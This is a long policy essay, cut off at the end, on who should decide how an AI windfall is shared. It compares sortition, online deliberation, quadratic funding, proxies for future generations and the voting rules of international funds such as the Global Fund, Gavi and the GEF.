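The largest recent gathering of governments on AI led to a non-binding summary, which shows how much such a meeting can be expected to do. The gathering was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly set up and which met in Geneva in July 2026. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes it as a platform for governments and others. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that it drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The co-chairs' summary covers the main themes and the points on which views were converging.

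Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the UN process cannot counter the technological dominance of the United States and China, but that it can help other countries strengthen their collective position. That would help Malawi, which could hardly bargain with an AI firm alone. But African representatives complained that high visa refusal rates keep their experts out of global dialogues, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's account of the meeting, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. Officials in the host country can therefore keep out people whom the UN has given a right to attend.

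### Seats for organised groups

A board can also reserve seats for organisations such as trade unions, charities and farmers' associations, as some international funds do. The organisations usually choose their own delegates, but somebody else first has to decide which organisations qualify for a seat. Some funds require separate majorities among donors and recipients.

Giving seats to organisations brings in people who know the subject and have members to answer to, but it favours those who can organise. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a large group whose members each gain a little tends to lose out to a small group whose members each gain a lot. Data labellers who work for the same contractor in Nairobi can find one another and form a union, but subsistence farmers live far apart, have little money for membership fees, and may never hear that a seat is available.

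International charities often speak for such people. In his foreword to the *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report* by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), the political theorist John Dryzek calls the work of global civil society valuable but demographically unrepresentative, because organisations from richer countries dominate it. If the body distributing the gains from AI also funds these charities, they will have a reason to avoid criticising it.

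### Sortition

Sortition chooses panel members by lottery, so nobody needs to organise or campaign. Governments have used such panels for advice on subjects as divisive as abortion, and lottery-chosen councils have also given away private money.

A lottery represents large groups well but often leaves out small ones. If 100 people are drawn at random from a population that is half female, the number of women will be between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. A group that makes up a share *p* of the population has a (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ chance of having no members drawn. That chance is about 37% for a group that makes up 1% of humanity, and about 90% for one that makes up 0.1%. Malawi, with about 0.27% of the world's people, would have no members in roughly three out of four assemblies of this size.

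Increasing the assembly to 1,000 members would help Malawi, which would be left out only about 7% of the time, but it would barely help Tuvalu, which would have a member in about one such assembly in 800.

These figures assume that everyone invited says yes. In practice, most people refuse, and volunteers tend to be older and more educated than the population. Organisers correct for this by stratified selection. They ask volunteers about characteristics such as age, sex, education and region, set a quota for each, and draw a panel that meets all the quotas. A quota of one seat for a group that makes up 1% of humanity cuts its chance of being absent from 37% to zero, provided at least one member volunteers.

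Quotas protect only the groups chosen in advance, and they can miss people who belong to two of those groups. For example, a panel that must be half female and half rural could meet both quotas with only urban women and rural men, leaving out rural women entirely. Setting a quota for every combination soon becomes impossible. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, point out that six characteristics with three values each produce more than 700 groups, far more than the seats on a typical panel.

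Many panels can meet the same quotas, so the organisers also need a way to choose among them. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) tested a common method on simulated populations. The method gave groups with quotas their proportional seats, but it was unfair to individuals and to groups without quotas. The paper proposes controlling each person's chance of selection directly. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) instead makes the choice of panel as random as the quotas allow. In effect, the organisers draw whole panels at random until one meets the quotas, though a computer can get the same result much faster. One advantage is that the organisers then have to justify only the quotas.

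Organisers would still have many choices to justify. Quotas for nationality alone might fill Malawi's seat with a lawyer from the capital, while quotas for income and internet access would give a farmer a better chance of being chosen. Organisers could also set quotas for opinions, such as whether AI firms deserve their profits, and any such choice would be political.

Small groups can be better represented if the panel's members change regularly. In an example from Kalaycı and Micha, one group makes up half the population, another a quarter, and two others an eighth each. On a panel of four, the largest group gets two seats, the next gets one, and the two small groups have equal claims to the last. If two panels sit in turn, each small group can have that seat once. By this reasoning, in a 100-seat world assembly with new members every year, Malawi would be entitled to one seat every four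 years and Tuvalu to one about every 8,200 years. Tuvalu would do better to share a quota with other small island states, which together have nearly 1% of the world's population.

### The Global Assembly of 2021

In 2021, the Global Assembly became the first citizens' assembly drawn from the whole world. Its 100 members discussed how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. Mellier and Wilson (2023), two of the organisers, describe it as a blueprint for a new piece of global governance, led by a representative group of the world's citizens.

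In the first of two selection stages, a computer picked 100 points on the map, with densely populated places more likely to be picked. Eighteen points were in China, eighteen in India and five in the United States, and the rest were in 46 other countries and territories. No Pacific island was picked, although several are among the places most at risk from climate change. Neither Malawi nor Kenya was picked, so the farmer and the data labeller could not have been selected.

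Local organisations then recruited four to six people near each point, 675 in all. A second lottery picked one person per point so that the group matched the world's population by sex, age, education and views on climate change. On these measures the match was very good. Half the members were women, and 32% had never attended school or had left before age 12.

The recruitment was less random than this suggests. The organisers had asked for at least two degrees of separation between recruiters and recruits, but Curato and colleagues found that some recruiters picked friends, colleagues or relatives of acquaintances. Some had good reasons. One recruiter in a Latin American city considered it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street, and in many places pandemic rules prohibited knocking on doors. Still, people who know someone at a local charity are probably better connected than their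 neighbours, and no quota corrected for that.

Members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, and each received $600. The discussions were in English, and 64% of the members needed a translator. Some translators reduced long personal stories to one sentence, and one member complained that a translator voiced his own opinions. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres on a motorbike to reach an internet connection, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Many members saw the assembly as a class and the facilitators as teachers, and they had little chance to question the experts, whose talks were prerecorded.

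The opinions voiced were also less varied than the membership. Nearly a third of the members had said on joining that climate change was not a global crisis, yet outright denial never came up in the discussions that Curato and colleagues analysed. Radical criticism of economic growth was also absent. The researchers suggest that the expert committee's choice of material may be partly responsible. A similar committee could narrow the discussion in a windfall assembly if, for example, it presented health programmes and cash as the options and never mentioned saving the money.

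The assembly presented its declaration at COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. The UN Secretary-General endorsed the project, and it appeared at seven events at the summit, but it had no formal route into the negotiations. The organisers concede that its effect on the summit was limited, and Curato and colleagues agree in a report that is otherwise fairly sympathetic. The report's lead author had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees.

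A windfall distributor could avoid some of these problems. It could ask a narrower question, such as how much to pay out this year and how much to invest, and commit in its charter to follow the answer or publish its reasons for refusing. It could also pay for more translators and more seats. The Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* mentions a hope of drawing 1,000 points in future. Changing who runs the process would be harder. About 85% of the assembly's members came from poorer countries, but 60% of the central organising group came from richer ones. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that the intended beneficiaries should play a leading role in designing any scheme to share AI's benefits, which would mean involving people like the farmer before drawing any names.

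### Large-scale online deliberation

Online deliberation gives up depth to include more people. Organisers recruit thousands of participants, show them arguments and one another's opinions, and use software to find points of agreement. The result is usually a picture of public opinion that the sponsor may use or ignore, rather than a decision.

The Collective Intelligence Project runs the largest effort of this kind on AI. Its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, reports six "Global Dialogues" with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. The organisers set recruitment targets for different groups, and AI tools translate and help to run the discussions. The analysis is designed to find majority views, minority concerns, and statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. A truly random sample of 10,000 people would represent small groups much more reliably than a smaller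 sample would. It would include about 27 Malawians and would almost never miss a group that makes up 0.1% of humanity.

The sample is not random, however, because people without internet access cannot easily join. The farmer would have to find someone with a phone and a connection, as some members of the Global Assembly did. The organisers also choose the topics and write the questions, and slightly different wording can change the answers. In one dialogue, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. This may reflect a low opinion of politicians more than a high opinion of AI.

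The Collective Intelligence Project reports that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results of its dialogues to test their assumptions and plan evaluations of AI systems. This is the organisation's own account, and it does not name any decision that a dialogue changed. Its partners include Anthropic and OpenAI, and its funders include Google's charity. A distributor that wanted the public's view of AI firms' money would need a sponsor with no stake in the answer, though these ties are no reason to dismiss the results. The published findings are mostly about how AI should behave, and nobody has yet run a deliberation on this scale about who should receive a windfall.

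The project plans to make the dialogues permanent in 2026, with repeated surveys of the same people and a yearly index of public trust. A distributor could use repeated surveys to ask recipients whether the previous year's spending had helped.

### Quadratic funding

Under quadratic funding, people vote with small gifts of money, and a formula decides how much a central fund adds. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, designed it for sponsors who want to support useful projects but do not know which ones to choose. Anyone may propose a project. If it receives gifts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *c*ₙ, its total funding is:

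(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

A hundred gifts of $1 yield (100 × 1)², or $10,000, of which the fund pays $9,900. One gift of $100 yields (√100)², or $100, so the fund adds nothing. The number of supporters therefore matters much more than how rich they are.

The formula is meant to solve the free-rider problem. Suppose a new well is worth $5 to each of 1,000 villagers. It is worth $5,000 to the village, but no selfish villager would pay more than $5 towards it, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Under the formula, an extra dollar from one villager raises the well's funding by the sum of the square roots of everyone's contributions, divided by the square root of her own. If her square root is a thousandth of the sum, her extra dollar adds $1,000, so she keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth only a thousandth of a dollar to her. The givers' fractions add up to one,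 so giving stops at the level an economist would choose, where another dollar of funding is worth one dollar to the village as a whole.

The proof assumes that each person has one account and acts alone. A person who opens 100 accounts and gives $1 from each to her own "project" turns $100 into $10,000. Paying out less does not solve the problem. Buterin and colleagues consider a fund that pays only a tenth of what the formula awards. Someone who gives $1 from each of 20 accounts still spends $20 and collects $40, and anyone with more than ten accounts can profit this way.

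Real people can do the same by colluding. If 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project, the fund that pays a tenth would give them $1 million, or $10,000 each. Buterin and colleagues point out that the members have a reason to cheat one another. A member who secretly gives nothing still collects $9,801 and keeps her $1,000, so she is $801 better off than if she had paid. A cartel of strangers might well collapse for this reason. An employer or a village chief could hold one together if they could watch people pay and punish those who did not.

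Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, studied the same weakness in a related system, quadratic voting, in which a person's votes equal the square root of the digital tokens they hold. Splitting the tokens equally among *n* accounts multiplies the votes by √*n*. They prove that charging a fixed fee per account does not prevent this. In one calculation based on real proposals, an attacker could win a $300 million vote on the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap for about $75,000. A reliable identity check would prevent such splitting, but hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, and most of them are poor. A check strict enough to prevent fraud would therefore shut out many of the people a windfall should reach.

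Quadratic funding has also caused trouble among honest users. Gitcoin, a platform that supports open-source software and other public goods, has used it to divide fixed pools of usually $50,000 to $200,000, so more money for one project means less for the rest. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, interviewed eight volunteers who helped manage the funding rounds, and six complained that the most popular projects got too much. They also prove that the formula overfunds projects when people give partly out of concern for others, because it counts the same benefit more than once. They designed a revised formula that accounts for connections between donors, and Gitcoin has since used it in 89% of its funding rounds to distribute just over $4 million. Eight interviews are not many, and Weyl helped design both formulas, but Gitcoin's continued use of the new one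 is better evidence.

For a global windfall, I would worry more about two other features of quadratic funding. First, people give their own money, so a shareholder who can give $10,000 as easily as the farmer can give $1 would have 100 times her weight. Buterin and colleagues assume that society has already distributed basic resources fairly. A distributor could avoid this problem by giving everyone the same number of credits to spend. Second, funding grows with the square of the number of supporters. If everyone in India gave $1 to one project and everyone in Tuvalu gave $1 to another, the Indian project would be owed about 21 billion times as much, or 146,000 times as much per person. That may make sense for a public good, which one more person can use at little extra cost, but it makes no sense for cash or medicine. Quadratic funding seems best suited to choosing between local projects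 such as wells and roads, after some other method has divided the money among regions.

### People not yet born

A windfall could last for generations, but people not yet born cannot vote, enter a lottery or donate to a project. The two main ways to protect them are to appoint a proxy to speak for them or to adopt a rule that saves money for them.

The best-known proxy for people not yet born is in Wales, where the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint for seven years. The commissioner can review how well public bodies consider the long term and make recommendations. Public bodies must publish their responses and follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot veto their decisions. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway near Newport that would have cost more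 than £1 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The First Minister cited the motorway's cost as well as its effect on the environment, so it is hard to tell how much Howe's opposition mattered.

A commissioner with similar powers over a windfall fund could make the trustees explain why they were spending so much now. She could also respond to surprises. If a new disease appeared, she could argue for research that would protect people for centuries, even though paying for it would shrink the fund. But a proxy with only a right to speak is easy to ignore or remove. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not replace him when his term ended in 2006.

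A saving rule works without anyone having to win the argument for saving each year. Suppose the distributor invested the whole $488 billion from the Clause's worked example and earned 3% a year after inflation. If it spent only that return, it could spend about $14.6 billion every year indefinitely. That is less than $2 a year for each person now alive, compared with a single payment of $60 each if it paid everything out at once.

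Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how rich future people will be. At 3% a year, a dollar grows to about $4.40 after 50 years. If people are no richer then than they are today, saving the dollar does more than four times as much good as giving it to the farmer now. If transformative AI has made them ten times richer, each dollar adds about a tenth as much to their wellbeing, again assuming that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. The $4.40 would then do less than half as much good as giving the farmer a dollar now. A fixed saving rule doesn't adjust for this difference, and later generations may well need the money least if AI firms do earn a windfall.

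A human proxy could take this into account, but people who do not exist yet cannot dismiss her, sue her or complain that she misunderstood them. The Welsh commissioner answers instead to the ministers who appointed her. Suppose one proxy for future people wants to save the money and another wants to spend it on educating today's children, whose own children would benefit. Both may be sincere, and no future person can say which of them is right. A delegate from Malawi might represent the farmer just as badly, but the farmer could find out and object.

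Defenders of proxies for future people can compare them to guardians, whom we appoint for babies even though babies cannot dismiss them. The comparison works best for narrow tasks, such as reporting that the trustees broke the saving rule, because living people can easily check the report. It is weaker when a proxy has to guess what people will want in 2300. A court can check on a guardian because a baby's basic needs are well known and the baby will one day be able to speak, but people born in 200 years may have needs that nobody can predict.

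This is a reason to combine the two methods and keep the proxy's job small. The charter could set the saving rule, and the proxy could have the right to inspect the accounts and take the trustees to court if they overspent. Trustees might need permission to depart from the rule in an emergency, and the proxy could argue against granting it. Living people could still repeal the rule or leave the proxy's post empty, and the future people harmed by this could not object.

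## How do international funds share votes between payers and recipients?

Several international funds have had to decide how to divide votes between those who pay and those who receive. The Global Fund pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and Gavi buys vaccines for poor countries. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) supports environmental projects under several UN treaties. The Green Climate Fund helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. The newest, the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, helps them with the climate damage they suffer anyway. None comes close to meeting the all-affected principle, because most seats go to governments and organisations and only a few to people who live with the problem.

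### Who sits on the boards

The Global Fund separates payers from recipients most clearly. Under bylaws amended in May 2022, its board has 20 voting members in two groups of ten (Global Fund, 2022). The donor group has eight seats for donors, plus one for a private foundation and one for business. The group for "implementers", the countries and organisations that carry out the programmes, has seven seats for developing countries, two for charities and similar organisations, and one for a person who lives with HIV or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. A contested motion must pass separately in both groups, with the support of two-thirds of the members present in each. This rule is called a double majority. When everyone is present, four members of either group can block a motion.

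Most countries share a seat on the Global Fund's board. The fund's *Constituencies* page shows that the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan each have their own, while Malawi and Kenya share one with the rest of Eastern and Southern Africa. A Malawian minister who wanted to speak up for the farmer would first have to persuade the other countries that share the seat.

The board can also approve motions without a meeting, unless four members of either group object. Blocking a motion to refuse funding, however, requires objections from four members of each group. Even if all ten implementers objected to refusing a grant, the refusal would stand unless four donors also objected. This is consistent with the ordinary rule, since a grant needs the consent of both groups, but it makes refusal the default.

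Gavi's payers and recipients share a board with many other groups. As of May 2026, the board had 18 seats for representatives, nine for independent individuals and one for Gavi's chief executive, who has no vote. Gavi's *Review of Statutes and By-Laws* (2017) lists five representatives of developing countries and five of donor governments. The World Health Organization, UNICEF, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, civil society and research institutes have one seat each. The vaccine industry has two, which puts companies that sell vaccines on the board of a fund that buys them. A contested decision needs two-thirds of the members voting, so if all 27 vote, it takes ten to block one, and neither the five recipient representatives nor the five donor representatives can do so alone.

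The GEF counts financial contributions directly in formal votes. Each of the 32 Council members casts the votes of the countries they represent, and can split them. According to the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), a motion needs support from 60% of all participating countries and from countries that have made 60% of all contributions. Recipients easily outnumber donors among the participating countries, but donors have made most of the contributions.

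The two climate funds count all board members' votes together, and a contested decision needs the support of four-fifths of those voting. The Green Climate Fund's board has 12 members from developed countries and 12 from developing ones. The Loss and Damage fund's board has 12 from developed countries and 14 from developing ones, with some of the 14 seats reserved for small island states and the least developed countries.

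| Fund | Payers' seats | Recipients' seats | Other voting seats | What a contested decision needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | 10, including a foundation and a business seat | 10, including charities and affected communities | None | Two-thirds of those present in each group |
| Gavi | 5 donor governments | 5 | 17 | Two-thirds of all votes cast |
| GEF | 14 from developed countries | 16 from developing countries | 2 from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 60% of countries and 60% of contributions |
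| Green Climate Fund | 12 | 12 | None | Four-fifths of votes cast |
| Loss and Damage fund | 12 | 14 | None | Four-fifths of votes cast |

All five boards try to reach consensus before they vote. The voting rule still matters, because a member who can be outvoted has a reason to compromise. In its early years, the Green Climate Fund had no way to vote when consensus failed, so a single member could hold up a decision. In July 2018 its board ended a meeting without approving any new projects, and a year later it adopted the four-fifths rule.

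The funds also differ in who can change their rules. The Global Fund's board may amend its bylaws at any time, subject to approval by the Swiss authority that supervises foundations. If Gavi's board members cannot agree, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against (Gavi 2018). The GEF needs consensus in an assembly of all its participating countries, which meets every four years. At CEPI, a fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases, amendments are decided at a members' meeting, which the chairs of its board and investors' council run jointly (CEPI 2023).

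### One proposal under five rules

Suppose each fund votes on whether to spend at least half its money in the poorest countries. Every recipient supports the proposal, and so do 60% of the donors, or as close to 60% as the number of seats allows.

A motion at the Global Fund needs yes votes from two-thirds of the donors present. If all ten implementers and six of the ten donors vote yes, the motion fails by one vote. If one of the four opposing donors misses the meeting, the same six votes are exactly two-thirds of the nine donors present, and the motion passes.

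At Gavi, five recipients and three donor governments provide eight of the 18 votes needed, so ten of the other 17 members would also have to agree. The nine independent members and one UN agency would be enough.

Whether a proposal passes a GEF vote depends on which donors object, as well as how many. In a group of ten donors, for example, the three largest might each have given 20% of all contributions, with the other seven sharing the remaining 40% equally. Six donors support a proposal and four object. If the objectors are the three large donors and one small one, the supporters account for only about 34% of the money, and the proposal fails. If the objectors are four small donors, the supporters account for about 77%, and it passes.

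Each of the two climate funds has 12 donor seats, so the closest either can get to 60% donor support is seven votes. If every recipient also votes in favor, a proposal at the Green Climate Fund gets 19 of 24 votes (79%) and fails by one vote. At the Loss and Damage fund, it gets 21 of 26 (81%) and passes, because developing countries have two more seats there. Those extra seats do not give recipients control, since all 14 recipients together still need seven donors to pass a proposal.

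### Royalties from the deep seabed

All five funds spend money that donors chose to give. Deep-seabed mining is the closest precedent for revenue that belongs to everyone. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared that the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction and the minerals on it are the "common heritage of mankind". Companies may mine there under contracts with the International Seabed Authority, which has about 170 members and is meant to share the royalties fairly among countries.

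The Authority's 36-member Council has separate groups for large consumers of minerals, countries that have invested in seabed mining, exporters of the same minerals, and developing countries. Most contested decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast and fail if a majority in any one group objects. The rules for sharing the money are harder to adopt, because the Council must agree on them by consensus before it sends them to the full membership.

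The Authority's finance committee has studied formulas that start from each country's population and give more weight to poorer countries. In a simple version, each person's weight would be inversely proportional to average income in her country. Average income is roughly $600 in Malawi and $54,000 in Germany, so each Malawian would count 90 times as much as each German. Malawi has 22 million people and Germany has 84 million, so Malawi would receive about 24 times as much as Germany in total. Other versions would reduce the effect of population so that very small states received more than a trivial amount.

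The committee has also considered putting the money into a common fund instead. One reason to do so is that the sums might be small. If royalties came to $500 million a year, an equal split would give each person in the world about six cents.

There is nothing to divide yet, because nobody has mined the international seabed commercially. The known deposits are several kilometres down and expensive to reach, many governments want a pause on environmental grounds, and in 2025 the Authority's members were still negotiating the rules for commercial mining. The Convention has a second source of revenue that has also paid nothing yet. A country that extracts oil or minerals from the outer part of its own continental shelf, more than 200 nautical miles from shore, owes the Authority 1% of the value of production in the sixth year, rising by one percentage point a year to 7%.

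A powerful country may also be able to avoid the seabed regime's royalties by staying out. The 1982 text required mining companies to transfer technology to developing countries on certain terms. A 1994 agreement removed that requirement after the United States and other industrial countries objected, but the United States still did not join. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, including for areas beyond national jurisdiction, and within days a mining company applied for one. If such mining goes ahead, the Authority will have no practical way to collect a royalty on it.

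### Do seats for recipients change decisions?

The evidence is limited. Researchers can give some villages more control than others and compare the results, but there is only one Global Fund, and nobody can observe how its board would have voted without its community members. Most studies therefore rely on interviews and the funds' own records.

The Global Fund goes furthest in sharing decisions within countries. To apply for money, a country normally needs a Country Coordinating Mechanism, a committee of officials, charities and people affected by the diseases. The committee writes the application, nominates the organisations that will run the grant and oversees their work. This means a charity for drug users can help decide how a government spends money on HIV, even if that government arrests drug users.

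In 2013, Andrew Harmer, Neil Spicer and colleagues published an interview study of how well this kind of support works in Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Ukraine. The interviews suggest that Global Fund money made civil society groups more professional, and that governments came to trust the groups more and listen to them more on HIV and drug policy. But the groups competed for the same grants, which caused resentment and made it harder for them to act together. Most of the people interviewed worked for such groups and had some reason to overstate their influence, though they were frank about the rivalry.

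The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) gives a fair idea of what recipients' seats achieve at board level. In July 2026, the board considered a staff proposal for a cheaper way of evaluating the Fund's work. Members from many constituencies, including the delegation, worried that the evaluators would lose their independence. The board took no decision, and the staff agreed to revise the plan. Because so many members shared the delegation's worries, it is hard to say how much its own seat mattered. The delegation reports no vote that it won or lost.

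At the same meeting, members discussed how to make the board more efficient. Several warned that smaller delegations, or more work outside formal meetings, could hurt the constituencies with the least money and technical support. Some implementing countries wanted a wider review of the board's composition so that the board would better reflect the countries with the most disease.

Gavi (2017) described the effort to strengthen developing countries' participation as "work in progress", particularly on its committees, which shape proposals before the board sees them. Gavi (2026) still listed stronger participation by these countries among the themes for an outside evaluation of its board. They have had five board seats throughout, which suggests that seats alone are not enough. A delegate also needs staff to read the papers, time to consult other countries and money to travel. The GEF pays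 the travel costs of Council members from developing countries, and a windfall distributor could add a research budget for them at little expense.

Recipients sometimes have more influence in another forum. The GEF's Council, a smaller board, chooses projects, but it must follow the priorities and eligibility criteria that members of the UN climate and biodiversity treaties set at their conferences. Developing countries are a large majority at those conferences, and no country's influence formally depends on how much it has paid.

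### Donors' power outside the boardroom

A donor who loses a vote can still decide how much to give next time. The Global Fund raises money in three-year cycles. For the current one it had $12.68 billion by July 2026, against an estimated need of $18 billion. The Developing Country NGO Delegation reports that 61 disease programmes in 35 countries will receive their final grants in this cycle. The implementers can block any motion they dislike, but they can't make donors provide the missing $5.3 billion. Participation also costs money. To address a $130 million gap in the Fund's operating budget, its staff proposed savings that included changing how the Fund pays for the country committees.

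Gavi's statutes provide that no board decision binds the organisations whose representatives sit on the board, so a donor can vote for a programme and then decline to pay for it. In June 2025 Gavi raised a little over $9 billion against a target of $11.9 billion. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, announced that the United States would give no more until Gavi changed its approach to vaccine safety, which gave the country more leverage over vaccine policy than any voting rule could have given one board member.

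The United States later lost its place on the board. A Gavi spokesperson told Devex, in *Scoop*, that donors divide their seats among themselves according to their financial commitments for each period, and that the United States had not yet pledged. The loss is small because the country can return whenever it chooses to pay. Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020) also allow the chair to invite major donors without a seat to closed sessions. Recipient countries always keep their five seats, but there is no similar rule for inviting those without one.

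Recipients may welcome one effect of the cuts. Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF* reports that Gavi, which has reduced its staff by a third, is giving countries more freedom to choose which vaccines to prioritise within a smaller budget.

The GEF, by contrast, counts every contribution since its pilot phase, so a donor that stops paying loses influence only as others give more. Suppose a country has given $4 billion out of $20 billion and then stops. After the others give another $5 billion, its share of the contribution vote falls from 20% to 16%. This rewards donors for past contributions and spares them from having to buy their influence again every few years. It also lets a country that no longer pays help decide how others' money is spent.

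New donors, by contrast, can contribute without getting a vote. The Global Fund's *Board Decisions* records the creation of a nonvoting seat for smaller public donors that have each pledged at least $10 million. To join a voting constituency, a new donor must pledge more than a set threshold for two funding cycles in a row. This requirement applies to donor governments but not to patients' representatives.

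Donors can also attach conditions to their contributions. American law limits the US share of contributions to the Global Fund to a third, so other donors must give two dollars for every dollar the US gives. France has set aside part of its pledge for a technical assistance programme that a French agency runs. Earmarking like this takes a decision away from the board without a vote. It can also keep a donor in the fund when its parliament would not pay into a common pool.

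The climate funds lost their largest potential contributor, the United States. In early 2025 it cancelled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund and left the board of the Loss and Damage fund, and in January 2026 it gave up its seat at the Green Climate Fund. The empty donor seat at the Loss and Damage fund makes it slightly easier for developing countries to reach a four-fifths majority, but that gain is small compared with the lost money.

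The most valuable power may be control over the assets left when a fund closes. If the Global Fund shuts down, its remaining assets go back to the donors, who must use them for similar purposes. Gavi's statutes forbid returning assets to donors and require that they go to another public-interest institution with a similar aim. If a fund for distributing AI windfalls adopted the Global Fund's rule, the firms paying into it might gain by letting it fail, an incentive that Gavi's rule would remove.

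### What carries over to AI

These voting rules are designed for funds with many payers. The Global Fund's donors fill ten seats, so no single donor can block a motion. The gains from AI, however, may come from a few firms or two states.

Suppose the United States and China created a fund, with the United States supplying 55% of the money and China 45%. Under the GEF's 60% rule, each would have a veto because neither could meet the contribution test alone. If the split were 70% to 30%, the larger payer would meet that test alone, so only it would have a veto. The Global Fund's rule, which is meant to protect donors as a group, requires the support of two-thirds of them, so with only two donors each would have a veto.

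Double majorities also require the drafters to classify each country as a payer or a recipient. China already contributes to the GEF and receives money from it, and India might do the same in an AI fund. Countries would care strongly which group they joined, because a vote carries more weight in a group of three than in a group of 150.

Donors' influence in the existing funds comes mostly from their freedom to stop paying, and a Windfall Clause is meant to remove that freedom by making the donation a debt. If the clause binds the firm, a distributor does not need to give the firm half the votes to keep it contributing. It could give the firm a right to inspect the accounts and to sue over misuse, and leave the choice of recipients to others. Firms may still refuse to sign without some control, but a seat negotiated before signing is better for everyone else than a veto that the firm can renew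 every three years by threatening to leave.

States would still be free to stop paying, since no court could easily force the United States or China to pay. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect these two rivals to use AI benefits to win allies. They point out that middle-sized powers supply much foreign aid but have far fewer AI resources to offer, so poorer countries would have fewer alternatives if they fell out with one of the two leaders. They also note that most countries have been left behind in space, despite UN language about exploring it for the benefit of all humanity. They fear that poorer countries will miss the benefits of AI in the short term and be shut out of governing it in the long term.

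The Global Fund is a partial counterexample, because the United States has been its largest donor and has accepted a board on which recipients can block any motion. But advanced AI might give a country a military advantage, which malaria drugs do not, so a government may well be more willing to share votes over money than votes over technology.

*Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024) discusses three things that countries could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips and skilled staff; access to finished AI systems; and the money that AI earns. Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, observes that sharing chips or models conflicts with export controls and with leading countries' wish to stay ahead. Chips are also of little use without people who can use them, and about a third of the world's population is not online.

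A board can control money much more easily than chips or access to AI models. A fund can collect cash from many sources, hold it in one account and let its board vote on where it goes, and a dollar buys the same number of malaria nets even if its donor is hostile. The country that supplies chips or model access keeps control of them. If a board voted to give Malawi access to an American model, the United States could block it by refusing the licence.

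*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, combines both kinds of sharing. Its framework would redistribute economic gains, transfer technology while building countries' capacity to use it, and prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. Including safety makes the plan more acceptable to the countries that own the technology, and some AI capabilities would be dangerous to share widely. But it also gives power to whoever decides what counts as dangerous. If the supplying countries decide alone, they can withhold almost anything on safety grounds, whatever voting rule the board uses. The seabed negotiations give reason to worry, since technology transfer was one of the first promises that the industrial countries negotiated away. An independent technical panel could make these judgments and publish its reasons.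 The Global Fund already uses a panel of outside experts to review applications, although its board appoints them and makes the final decision.

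## Does giving recipients a say change how money is spent?

A seat on an international board lets one delegate speak for millions of recipients. Participatory grantmaking involves recipients more directly, because the people a grant is meant to benefit help decide who gets it. Foundations have mostly used it for small sums, but governments and aid agencies have tried related methods in villages and cities. Some of those trials were randomised experiments, so the evidence is much better than the evidence on international boards.

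Giving recipients a say might change which projects get money, leave people better off, or make them regard the result as fair. Each effect needs its own evidence, because voting can make villagers happier with a road that their leaders would have chosen anyway.

### How participatory grantmaking works

In any grant round, someone has to set the criteria, invite applications, check eligibility, choose the winners and find out how the money was spent. Recipients can take part at every stage, and setting the criteria may matter most. For example, a fund that requires audited accounts probably excludes most farmers' groups in Malawi before the winners are chosen.

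FRIDA, a fund for young feminist groups, lets applicants help choose which groups get grants. Eligible groups read the other proposals from their region and vote for the ones they prefer. They can't vote for their own. Staff and advisers then check the groups with the most votes. The voters know the field, and groups that aren't funded still learn what others nearby are doing. But the voters are also competing for the same money, and a group that wanted to cheat could vote for weak proposals to improve its own chances.

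The Red Umbrella Fund, which supports sex workers' organisations, uses a panel instead. A committee of mostly current and former sex workers assesses the applications and recommends which to fund. A steering committee, also mostly sex workers, makes the final decision. Panel members can compare all the applications and talk through the doubtful ones. However, most sex workers have no vote, so the decisions depend a good deal on who picks the panel.

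Funders can pay for community projects without giving communities this kind of control. In September 2026, Humanity AI, a $500 million initiative of American foundations, offered $10 million for projects in which communities shape how AI is built and used. It set the subject areas itself, limited the offer to US nonprofits, and announced no role for communities in choosing the winners (Humanity AI, 2026).

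### The Austrian council that gave away €25 million

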